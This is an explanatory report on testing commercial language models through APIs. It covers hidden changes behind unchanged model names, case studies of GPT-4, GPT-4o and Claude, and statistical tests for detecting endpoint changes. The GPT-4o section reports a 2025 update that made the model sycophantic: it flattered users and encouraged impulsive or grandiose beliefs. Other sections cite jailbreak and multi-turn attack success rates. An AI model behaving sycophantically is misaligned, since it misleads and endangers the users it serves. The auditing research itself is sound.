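# Evaluating AI models from outside through an API: the limits of reproducibility and the guarantees oversight needs

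## What an outside tester measures through an API

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell the use of their language models without handing over the models themselves. A customer's program sends a text prompt to the company's servers through an API (application programming interface) and receives an answer. Researchers, campaign groups and regulators test commercial models through the same API. They send a set of prompts, grade the answers and publish a score. They have black-box access, which *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines as the ability to design inputs, submit them and analyse the outputs. The provider, the company that develops the model and usually serves it, controls everything between input and output and can change it at any time.

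Suppose a tester sends 200 requests for dangerous advice to a model in March and counts 120 harmful answers, or 60%. In June a regulator sends the same 200 requests to the same model name and counts 80, or 40%. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that wide, but the answers don't show what caused it. The provider may have retrained the model or given its name to a different model. It may have rewritten the hidden instructions that precede each prompt, added a filter, changed a default setting, or begun sending some requests to a more cautious model. The regulator may also have graded the answers differently.

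In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play a user drifting into delusion or conspiracy theory over 20 turns, and graded how far ChatGPT's models encouraged or resisted the drift. When they tested the same API endpoint (one model as served by one company at one API address) two months apart, they found "a complete reversal in behavior". According to OpenAI's documentation, the model names they used exist so that developers can evaluate the model behind the ChatGPT website. OpenAI may therefore have swapped in a newer model, but the researchers could not confirm this from the conversations alone.

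### One request, step by step

Each API request includes a model name. Some names identify a snapshot, which is a fixed version of a model. Others are aliases, which the provider can point to a different snapshot over time. The form of the name doesn't reliably show which kind it is. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model, while `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a snapshot. OpenAI's `chat-latest` follows the model in ChatGPT, although OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) calls it a "snapshot". The changelog lists updates to it on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November, so anyone who tested `chat-latest` in September and again in December tested two different models.

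A router then picks the server that will handle the request, and sometimes the model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that ChatGPT may switch to another model for a single message when a conversation touches on sensitive or emotional topics. The choice of server can also matter, because servers process requests in batches and the size of the batch affects tiny rounding errors in the arithmetic. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) ran six openly downloadable models on their own setup and found that changing the batch size alone switched about 4% of test items between correct and incorrect.

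The model may also receive a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the user's text that the user may not see. Even if a tester leaves this field blank, the provider may add one. When Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) left it blank for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in *Dating the Model*, the model could still give the day's date because OpenAI's servers had inserted it.

The prompt may also pass through a safety classifier, a separate model that screens prompts or answers and can block or redirect them. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) reports that Meta AI's chatbot stops harmful requests this way before the main model responds.

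If a prompt gets through, the system uses the model's weights, which are numbers set during training, and the text so far to compute a score *z* for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It then picks a token at random, with probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. Lowering the temperature concentrates the choice on the highest-scoring tokens, and by convention a setting of 0 means always taking the top one. The system adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation. The provider decides which settings a tester may change. OpenAI, for example, allows no custom temperature for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. A second classifier may screen the finished answer before the tester receives it.

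Keeping the same model name therefore holds only part of this path constant. Anthropic promises not to change the weights behind a model ID, but warns that its router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, and that such updates occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. Bug fixes can also change results. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026, and three days later repaired a fault in image encoding that had degraded how both models understood pictures. It advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. The model names stayed the same, so an image test from those first three days measured the models with a defect they no longer have. OpenAI announced the repair. Without a notice tied to a named version and a date, it would have been what *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) calls a silent update.

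### The answer as a draw

The whole path fits in one expression. An answer *y* is a random draw from the distribution

P(*y* | *x*; *w*, *s*, *c*, *r*, *f*)

| Symbol | Meaning | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| *x* | the prompt, with any instructions the tester adds | the tester |
| *w* | the weights | the provider |
| *s* | the provider's own system prompt | the provider |
| *c* | settings such as temperature | the tester in part, the provider for the rest |
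| *r* | serving and routing | the provider |
| *f* | filters on prompts and answers | the provider |

The served system consists of the weights together with *s*, *c*, *r* and *f*. A test score is an average over many outputs sampled from that system, so it describes the whole system and can change while the weights stay the same.

The fall from 60% to 40% could come from new weights. It could also come from a filter that catches a third of the harmful answers, or from a router that sends half the requests to a second model with a harmful rate of 20%, since the average of 60 and 20 is 40. The regulator sees 40% in each case, but the three cases call for different responses. Safer weights carry over to every product built on the model, while a filter protects only the people whose requests pass through it, and a routing rule lasts only until someone edits it.

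Steel and colleagues tried to draw harmful content out of ChatGPT with the same multi-turn attacks through the API and through the consumer app. They succeeded in 62% of runs through the API and 38% in the app. The app had extra safeguards, but it also ran different models. It mostly used GPT-5.3-mini and sometimes the flagship GPT-5.5, while the API test used GPT-5.3-chat. They concluded that they could not separate the effect of the safeguards from that of the model. Casper and colleagues treat this as a general limit of black-box access, because a tester needs deeper access to study a filter apart from the model behind it.

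### Three meanings of "reproducible"

Readers who ask whether a result is reproducible may want to know whether the same test gives the same result again, whether another team would reach the same conclusion, or whether the result describes what the public uses. A test can do well on one of these and badly on another.

Exact repetition is the most fragile. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran three sets of multiple-choice questions twice a day for a week in December 2025 on a dated snapshot of GPT-5.1 at temperature 0. The two scores for each set always matched within a day, but accuracy on one set, GPQA, varied by up to 4% across the week. They attribute this to the date in the hidden system prompt. That seems plausible, because they saw similar swings in open models when they changed only the date, but nobody outside can rule out some other change to a closed endpoint from one day to the next.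 Abraham and Bucknall point out that a temperature of 0 reduces randomness within a snapshot but does not guarantee that the provider is still serving that snapshot later.

Two teams testing a model on different days can get different results on particular questions and still report nearly the same overall score. Zahran and colleagues found that moving from one plausible date to another switched a median of 6.6% of items between correct and incorrect, but most of the switches cancelled out, and overall accuracy typically moved by only 2.3 percentage points. A claim that a model answers about 70% of the questions correctly would survive a change of that size, but a claim that it ranks first might not. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues changed the inserted date from 26 to 27 June 2024, the top two models on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, traded places.

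Conclusions can also change when the model's answers stay the same. The self-audit *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) re-examined a ranking of eight model variants and found that the full ranking did not hold up. Several other results depended on undocumented choices in the analysis, such as how long to wait before classifying a slow model as unavailable. A regulator with perfect logs of the original run could therefore still reach a different conclusion.

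An API result can also be reproducible without describing the product the public uses. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) put identical questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the API and the public chatbot within seconds of each other, and repeated this five times. The API versions scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average and were 2.1 points more consistent from run to run. Providers do not generally disclose which version produced a given chatbot answer, so the researchers had to match each chatbot to the closest documented API model. Part of the gap may therefore come from different models, but that would not make API scores a better guide to what the public gets.

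### Why oversight asks for more

In ordinary research, a result that fails to repeat is a nuisance that other studies will eventually correct. But a finding that a regulator acts on has to withstand a challenge from a company with strong reasons to dispute it, perhaps after a penalty or many months later.

In October 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported that GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 63 of 120 prompts, against 52 of 120 for the older GPT-4o. MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025) reports that the group urged EU regulators to intervene under the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. OpenAI replied, Futurism reported, that the group had tested the API and not the chatbot, which has further safeguards, and that the results did not reflect improvements made to ChatGPT in early October. MLex had summarised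 the finding as one about GPT-5 "when integrated into ChatGPT", but OpenAI rejected extending the API results to the chatbot.

OpenAI's own figures give some support to the second half of the reply. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares ChatGPT's default model of 15 August with the version launched on 3 October. On a set of mental-health conversations chosen to be difficult, the share of answers free of disallowed content rose from 27% to 93%. On conversations about emotional dependence, it rose from 51% to 98%. The campaigners could therefore have been right about the API model they tested, and OpenAI about the chatbot in October. The comparison with GPT-4o is weaker evidence, because chance would produce a gap of 11 in 120 about one time in seven if the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples. The addendum came from the company under criticism, and to check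 it outsiders would have needed the August version of ChatGPT, which users no longer had.

This problem gets worse over time because providers retire models. On its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and three months for specialised variants such as the chat models, unless safety or compliance requires faster action. An investigation and an appeal can easily outlast either period, so the model may no longer be available when a tribunal asks for the test to be repeated.

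### What black-box testing does well

Outside testing is still useful. Testers need only an account and a budget for queries to begin, and they don't need a company to agree to their questions. In October 2025, the Dutch Data Protection Authority published a test of four chatbots as voting advisers, eight days before a national election, according to The Jakarta Post's *Don't ask AI how to vote, says Dutch watchdog* (2025). The University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) reports that the same two parties came out on top in more than 56% of cases whatever the user asked, and in over 80% for one chatbot. Negotiating access to the models' internals would probably have delayed the results until after the vote.

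Outside testers can also put rival companies through the same test, which none of those companies is well placed to do impartially. Steel and colleagues at McGill University ran 420 attacks on products from four providers while Canada's parliament was considering an online-safety bill. The attacks succeeded in 2% of runs against the API of Anthropic's Claude Haiku and in 62% against Google's Gemini. A change of date or batch size is very unlikely to explain a difference of 60 points, though its effect could easily exceed a difference of two or three. One well-documented instance is enough to show that a product can produce a certain kind of harmful answer.

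Providers' terms of service can limit this independence. Abraham and Bucknall read the terms of nine providers and found that six restrict benchmarking. Some do so outright, while others prohibit building competing products, which a company could interpret to include benchmarking.

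## Changes behind an unchanged name: ChatGPT, GPT-4o and Claude, 2023 to 2025

By early summer 2023, many regular users of ChatGPT believed that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March, was getting worse. OpenAI denied having made it worse. In July, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reported measurements that many readers took as proof that the users were right.

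### GPT-4, March and June 2023

OpenAI's API then offered March and June snapshots of both GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. The researchers, from Stanford and UC Berkeley, put the same questions to all four. In the test that drew most attention, they asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime and told the models to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. The June GPT-4 had also stopped writing out its reasoning, and its average answer was 3.8 characters long, down from 821 in March.

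"How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" tested programming with the 50 newest "easy" problems on LeetCode, a practice site with an automatic judge. The judge received each answer exactly as the model wrote it, and accepted 52% of GPT-4's answers in March 2023 and 10% in June.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointing out that all 500 numbers were prime. A model could therefore score 100% by always answering "yes" or zero by always answering "no", whether or not it could do arithmetic. So they tested the four snapshots on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes and with no factor below 30, so that the last digit would not reveal the answer. They concluded that the March GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime", the June GPT-4 almost always guessed "composite", and all four snapshots were equally bad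 at the task. In its long answers, the March GPT-4 usually listed the divisors it needed to try and then, without trying any, said that none of them worked.

Chen and colleagues later added composites to their test, and on this version GPT-4's score fell less, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. If half the questions were primes and the scores on those stayed as before, the June snapshot got nearly every composite right and nearly every prime wrong, as a model that always says "no" would. But on the same assumptions, the March snapshot got about 70% of the composites right, which does not fit a model that almost always guesses "prime". A likely reason for the mismatch is that Narayanan and Kapoor chose harder composites. Most composites are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and a model can spot those without really testing for primality. The March snapshot may therefore have shown some skill that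 the June one did not, though much less than the original 97.6% suggested.

The fall in the programming score came from formatting. The prompt asked for code only, but the June snapshots added the marks that make a chat window display text as code, and the judge rejected the result as invalid Python. When Chen and colleagues stripped out the extra text, GPT-4's acceptance rate rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. With 50 problems that gain could be chance, but the score no longer fell. The formatting change would still have broken any customer's software that ran GPT-4's answers directly.

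| GPT-4 test | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Primes only | 97.6% correct | 2.4% correct |
| Primes and composites | 84.0% correct | 51.1% correct |
| Code, as written | 52% accepted | 10% accepted |
| Code, extra text removed | 52% accepted | 70% accepted |
| Counting "happy" numbers, told to reason step by step | 83.6% correct | 35.2% correct |
| The same, without that instruction | 27.0% correct | 32.0% correct |
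| Survey questions on opinions | 97.6% answered | 22.1% answered |
| US medical licensing exam | 86.6% correct | 82.4% correct |

Narayanan and Kapoor complained more broadly that readers had mistaken a change in behaviour for a loss of capability. A capability is something a model can do under some prompt, while behaviour is what it does with a particular prompt, so a model may have a capability without showing it. They argued that a model gets its capabilities from pre-training, which is so expensive that companies never repeat it for the largest models. Fine-tuning comes afterwards, costs far less and happens regularly, and it can bring out or suppress those capabilities. They therefore expected capabilities to stay much the same between updates while behaviour varied a lot.

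The happy-number test supports them. (A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1.) Without an instruction to reason step by step, GPT-4 did slightly better in June than in March. It did worse only with that instruction, which added 56.6 points in March but only 3.2 in June. The June snapshot seems to have stopped following the instruction rather than lost the ability to count.

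Whether that is reassuring depends on what a tester wants to know. If the question is whether a model could help build a weapon, the tester is measuring capability, and a wrong answer or a refusal settles little because another prompt may bring the skill out. How often a chatbot gives harmful answers is a question about behaviour, and GPT-4's behaviour had changed a great deal. In March it directly answered 21 of 100 questions it was supposed to refuse, and in June it answered 5. When Chen and colleagues added a popular jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's refusals, the share it answered fell from 78% in March to 31% in June. An auditor who tested the March snapshot would have described the June one poorly.

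OpenAI openly offered the March and June versions as separate snapshots, and anyone with an account could run both on the same day. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore find the flaw in the prime test without OpenAI's help, and Chen and colleagues could rerun each snapshot to check how much of the difference was chance. On the opinion survey, GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers between March and June, while two runs of the same snapshot disagreed on 2.8% of answers for March and 7.0% for June. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls this rerun the closest published counterpart of its own null test.

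Outsiders could not establish why the answers had changed. Chen and colleagues guessed that OpenAI had added a stronger safety layer in June. In July, OpenAI conceded that performance might have got worse on some tasks, according to an article reposted by the Genetic Literacy Project. The software developer Simon Willison doubted that GPT-4 had declined at all and suggested that the lack of release notes might matter more (Willison, 2023). Narayanan and Kapoor added that OpenAI kept its snapshots for only a few months, so even the side-by-side comparison could not be repeated after that.

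### GPT-4o, April 2025

Users of the ChatGPT website could not make that kind of comparison when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began the rollout on 24 April and finished it the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

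Over the weekend, users posted examples on social media. In one that Fortune described, GPT-4o enthusiastically encouraged a person who claimed to feel like a "god" and a "prophet". About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday, OpenAI had also concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

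Someone who asked GPT-4o the same question every day that week could therefore have received answers from the old model, the new model, the new model under different hidden instructions, and the old model again. In the notation of the previous section, OpenAI changed *w*, then *s*, then *w* again, without changing the name GPT-4o.

It is less clear whether the update reached the API. OpenAI's accounts mention only GPT-4o in ChatGPT, but the company also sold API access to `chatgpt-4o-latest`, an alias documented as pointing to the GPT-4o snapshot currently used in ChatGPT. If the alias worked as documented, it served the sycophantic version for a few days. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* do not settle whether it did. The entry for an earlier update, on 27 March, names the alias, but the entry for 25 April names no API model. A month before the incident, Willison (2025) had warned that the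 alias was risky to build software on because it tended to change without warning.

Some accounts are more definite than this evidence allows. The newsletter article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* identifies the withdrawn version as `gpt-4o-2025-04-25` and reports that OpenAI went back to `gpt-4o-2024-11-20`. Neither identifier appears in OpenAI's accounts of the incident. The release notes also list updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in January and March 2025, so the "previous" version was more probably the March one. The article's version of events implies that a dated snapshot changed, but nothing OpenAI published suggests that one did. Developers who used the plain name `gpt-4o` were probably unaffected too, because it pointed to the snapshot of 6 August 2024, according to a reply in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Why Does OpenAI's API Struggle to Match ChatGPT's Commercial Response Quality*.

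OpenAI had tested the update before launch. Its automated evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but sycophancy was not on their list of things to look for, and none of the tests that decided a launch measured it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm done by malicious users. OpenAI launched the update because of the good evaluation results and user response, despite the testers' doubts. It now thinks that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone combined badly. One of them rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, which weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.

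An outside tester repeating the usual maths and coding benchmarks would probably also have missed the problem. The release note was no help in finding it, as OpenAI wrote there that GPT-4o was now "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". The note had a date but no version name, so the change counts as a silent update in Abraham and Bucknall's sense, even though OpenAI had announced it.

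This was one of a series of updates. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in under a year, each with new training after the pre-training stage. According to its release notes, the January 2025 update extended the model's knowledge from November 2023 to June 2024, and the March update improved its coding. That weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that capabilities stay the same from one update to the next. OpenAI has not always been able to describe the changes itself. In August 2024 it told users that it would like to explain how GPT-4o's responses had changed, but that how to measure and communicate such changes was still a research problem.

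After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, to let problems with personality or honesty block a launch even when the metrics looked good, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It has kept the last promise unevenly. OpenAI listed limitations of a June 2025 update to ChatGPT's voice mode, but its release notes for GPT-5.2 Instant on 10 February 2026 and GPT-5.3 Instant on 16 March 2026 mention only improvements. OpenAI did not promise to give each ChatGPT update its own identifier or to keep replaced versions available for testing. The screenshots show that GPT-4o flattered people that weekend, but outsiders can no longer measure how much more often it did so than the previous version, because OpenAI named no snapshot that preserves the withdrawn model.

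### Claude, August and September 2025

Users of Anthropic's Claude began to complain of worse answers in August 2025, although Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, had not chosen to release a different model. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three overlapping faults in the infrastructure that serves the models. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip (Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs) and sells it through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Each kind of chip needs its own optimisations, which can introduce their own errors.

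| Fault | Models and dates in 2025 | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4, from 5 August; Anthropic began the fix on 4 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, 25 to 28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September | no figure given |
| Faulty choice of tokens | Haiku 3.5, from late August to 4 September; probably some requests to Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | no figure given |

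The routing fault sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 with a one-million-token context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests across its servers made the fault much more common. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the fault peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in one hour on 31 August. Routing was "sticky", so after one message went to a wrong server, the user's next message was likely to go there too. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to a wrong server.

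A wrong setting on the TPU servers caused the corruption fault. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong in the answer, which put Thai or Chinese characters in English sentences or obvious errors in code.

The fault in choosing tokens was the hardest to find. Before Claude picks its next token, the system discards the least likely candidates and keeps those whose combined probability reaches a threshold, usually 0.99 or 0.999. This requires ranking the candidates, and Anthropic used an approximate ranking because it was faster. Any mistakes were supposed to fall among the unlikely tokens. In December 2024 engineers noticed that the most likely token sometimes vanished, because parts of the calculation ran at different numerical precision and gave different results for which token was most likely. They added a workaround, then removed it in late August 2025 when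 they rewrote the code and believed they had fixed the cause. The workaround had masked a deeper bug, in which the approximate ranking returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes. The same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic has since switched to an exact ranking.

Anthropic's own evaluations detected none of these faults. One reason, according to the postmortem quoted by Willison (2025), is that Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes", so a final answer can still be right despite a stray token. The evaluations were also noisy. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the faulty conversations, and each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic did not at first connect them with its server change that day. In its incident log, *Model output quality*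 (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the bugs. One commenter quoted by InfoQ was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, the small automatic checks that programmers routinely write for each piece of code.

A little arithmetic shows why a benchmark would struggle. If a healthy server scores *A*, a wrong one scores *B*, and a share *q* of requests goes to wrong servers, the tester sees

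score = (1 − *q*)*A* + *qB*

With *q* at 0.8%, the score can fall by at most 0.8 points, even if every misdirected answer is wrong. A tester sending 200 prompts would expect fewer than two to be misdirected. The number would be 32 in the worst hour, enough to notice if the answers were much worse, but Anthropic has not said how much worse they were. Sticky routing also makes bad answers arrive in clusters, so one tester might get almost nothing else while another, working at the same time, sees nothing wrong. Both would be overconfident in their results if they treated the answers as independent draws.

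Outsiders could have caught the corruption with a script that counted Thai characters in English answers, and Anthropic has since added a similar check to its own release process. Comparing platforms might also have helped, because the routing fault affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and under 0.0004% on Vertex AI, and the other faults did not affect those platforms. A tester who sent the same prompts through Bedrock and Anthropic's own API on 31 August might have found a difference in performance, and could then have suspected the servers rather than the weights. The tester would still have needed Anthropic to find out which server setting or line of code was responsible.

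Anthropic says it never lowers quality to cope with demand. Its account is detailed enough to be convincing, but outsiders cannot confirm it, because deliberately lowering quality on some requests could produce the same scattered complaints. On 9 September the incident log described two faults and gave 4 September as the end of the routing fault. The postmortem of 17 September described three faults and showed that the routing fix was not fully rolled out until mid-September. A researcher who relied on the log and discarded only the results from before 5 September may therefore have kept some bad ones. Complaints returned in 2026, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of them to three changes in Claude Code and related products. None of these changes affected the API.

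### New version, alias update or serving fault

Each new version has its own identifier. If a test report gives that identifier, its result applies to a specific model, and others can check it until the provider retires the snapshot. A report that gives an alias also needs a date, which helps only if the provider publishes when it switched the alias to another version. The reversal that Kirgis and colleagues found over two months probably involved an alias, as did the changes to GPT-4o in the ChatGPT menu.

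A fixed snapshot does not protect against serving faults. Anthropic attributed Claude's problems in August 2025 solely to infrastructure bugs, which affected even customers who had specified an exact model ID. A provider also can't give advance notice of a fault, as it can for a planned release, because it has to find the fault first. The log entry giving the dates of the routing fault appeared 35 days after the fault began. Anyone who had tested Sonnet 4 in the meantime needed the time and platform of each request to identify suspect results, and only Anthropic could know which requests had actually gone to the wrong servers.

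A single update can also include both intended and accidental changes. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI deliberately shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent reasoning on ChatGPT's Standard and Light settings. The same update accidentally shortened it on the Extended setting, and OpenAI restored the longer time there on 4 February. Users who timed the answers on all three settings could not have told from the timings alone which cuts OpenAI had intended.

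## Detecting undisclosed changes: statistical tests on live endpoints

An outside monitor can send an endpoint the same prompts every hour or every day and check whether the answers have changed, rather than wait for customers to complain, as they did about Claude in August 2025. But answers vary at random even when the provider has changed nothing, so the monitor needs a way to tell a real change from chance.

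Statisticians treat detecting a change as a two-sample test. The tester samples the endpoint's answers at two different times and calculates the p-value, which is how often two samples would differ by at least as much as these do if the distribution of answers had stayed the same. If the p-value falls below a threshold chosen in advance, commonly 5%, the tester concludes that the distribution has changed. At a 5% threshold, an unchanged endpoint sets off a false alarm in 5% of tests. The test's power is its chance of catching a real change, and it grows with the size of the change and the number of answers sampled.

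P and Q can come from different endpoints. A tester can compare two companies' endpoints for the same model. If the developer has published the weights, the tester can also compare a commercial endpoint with a copy they run themselves.

### Comparing whole answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, used such a test to check whether companies hosting Meta's Llama models were serving the weights Meta had published. In the main version, they asked the model to continue 25 short Wikipedia passages in five languages and collected about ten continuations per passage, each up to 50 tokens long.

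To compare two answers to the same prompt, they count the positions at which both have the same token. Call this count *k*. If *y* and *y*′ are answers from P, and *z* and *z*′ are answers from Q, the distance between the distributions is

MMD = E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] + E[*k*(*z*, *z*′)] − 2E[*k*(*y*, *z*)]

where E means the average. MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, and statisticians call this choice of *k* a Hamming kernel. Suppose two answers from the same source typically agree at 20 positions out of 50, but answers from different sources agree at only 17. The distance is then 20 + 20 − 34 = 6, before rescaling. If P and Q are the same, it should be close to zero. To find out how close, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recompute the distance after each shuffle. A real difference stands out because few of the shuffled distances are as large as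 the original.

In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that had been quantized (given lower-precision weights, which makes them cheaper to run) or watermarked (altered so that their word choices carry a hidden statistical mark). The test is weaker when an API returns only text, because the tester then has to compare characters instead of tokens. In that setting it detected a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B every time, but an 8-bit version only 7% of the time, little better than the false-alarm rate.

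In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues applied the character version to 31 endpoints run by nine companies. They leniently passed any endpoint that matched the weights at either of two standard precisions. Eleven endpoints still failed, including all four of Perplexity's and three of the four on Amazon Bedrock. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model.

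The true number of altered endpoints may be higher. Together AI disclosed that it used quantization and yet passed every test, which fits the test's weakness against 8-bit models. (Liang co-founded Together AI. The paper discloses this and adds that the company did not see the results before publication.)

### Logprob tracking

Each of these audits cost less than a dollar, but detecting when a change happened requires repeating the test constantly. DailyBench ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a much cheaper signal. Some APIs return logprobs, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the most likely next tokens. A logprob gives more direct information about these probabilities than a sampled token, which is a single random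 draw.

Their method, logprob tracking, works as follows:

1. Send the endpoint the single letter "x", ask for one token of output and request the logprobs. Depending on the provider, between 5 and 20 come back.
2. Repeat the request to collect *N* responses in each of two periods.
3. List every token that appears in any response. If a token is missing from one response, give it the lowest logprob in that response, since its true value cannot be higher.
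4. Average each token's logprob over each period. If token *i* has averages *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ, and there are *n* tokens, compute S = (1/*n*) Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|.
5. Shuffle the responses between the two periods many times and recompute S after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which S is at least as large as it was originally.

The averaging is necessary because logprobs fluctuate slightly between identical requests, for numerical reasons that a later section explains. A one-letter prompt is enough because fine-tuning and quantization typically alter all of a model's weights, and so affect its response to almost any prompt. A 33-token prompt did only about 1% better than the letter "x".

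To measure sensitivity, the researchers built a benchmark called TinyChange, which contains 58 altered versions of each of five open models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. They made some versions by training the model for another 1 to 512 steps, with a single conversation per step, and others by deleting some of the weights or adding random noise to them. They scored each detection method by its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher reading for an altered model than for an unaltered one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

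| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Tokens per test, in and out | Yearly cost at GPT-4.1 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | 28 and 20 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from MMLU | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | 210,000 and 9,900 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | 29,000 and 20,000 | $146 |

Logprob tracking clearly costs less than the algebra questions, but its lead in overall accuracy is uncertain because the two methods' intervals overlap. It was also better at detecting very small changes. It reliably detected the deletion of about one weight in a thousand, whereas model equality testing did so only when half the weights were deleted. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights far less than ordinary training does.

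The yearly costs cover one sample per prompt each hour. A test that compares ten samples with ten others therefore takes most of a day, and the monitor detects a change some hours after it happens.

### 189 endpoints in 2025

Chauvin and colleagues then sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers and collected over 1.7 million responses in a little over four months.

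With a 5% threshold, a monitor that ran a test every hour would raise about 440 false alarms a year on an endpoint that never changed. The researchers therefore set a much stricter rule. They compared each run of 24 hourly samples with the run before it, and flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This rule will miss small changes, including many that the method caught on TinyChange.

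The researchers flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. They had no independent record to check these against, so they asked some of the providers about the earlier ones, but none confirmed or denied any particular change. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said that they could not share details, and Nebius added that it made changes regularly.

Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 changes. Anyone who downloads a model's weights has a copy that never changes, but a host can quantize the weights or swap them for others, and the same weights can produce different answers on different software. The imbalance is also smaller than it looks, because 152 of the 189 endpoints belonged to companies that mainly serve open models.

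### How long does an endpoint stay the same?

An auditor would like to know how likely an endpoint is to stay unchanged until an investigation ends. The field study allows a rough estimate. Its endpoints add up to 42.8 years of observation, so 37 changes amount to 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes arrive at random at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in *t* years is

P(no change) = e^(−λ*t*)

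With λ = 0.86, an endpoint has a 65% chance of staying unchanged for six months and a 42% chance of staying unchanged for a year. The study followed the average endpoint for less than three months, so the one-year figure is an extrapolation.

OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years, but their rate of change could still be as high as 0.43 a year. This is the upper limit at 95% confidence, found by solving e^(−6.9λ) = 0.05 for λ, the yearly rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing no changes in that time. At that rate, an endpoint would have a 35% chance of changing within a year. To show with the same confidence that an endpoint has at least a 95% chance of lasting a year unchanged, a monitor would need about 60 endpoint-years without a change.

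| Provider | Endpoint-years | Suspected changes | Chance of a year without change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 4.1 | 9 | 11% |
| Lambda | 3.2 | 6 | 15% |
| Azure | 1.6 | 2 | 29% |
| Crusoe | 1.1 | 1 | 40% |
| Nebius | 8.2 | 7 | 43% |
| Chutes | 13.0 | 11 | 43% |
| xAI | 2.8 | 1 | 70% |
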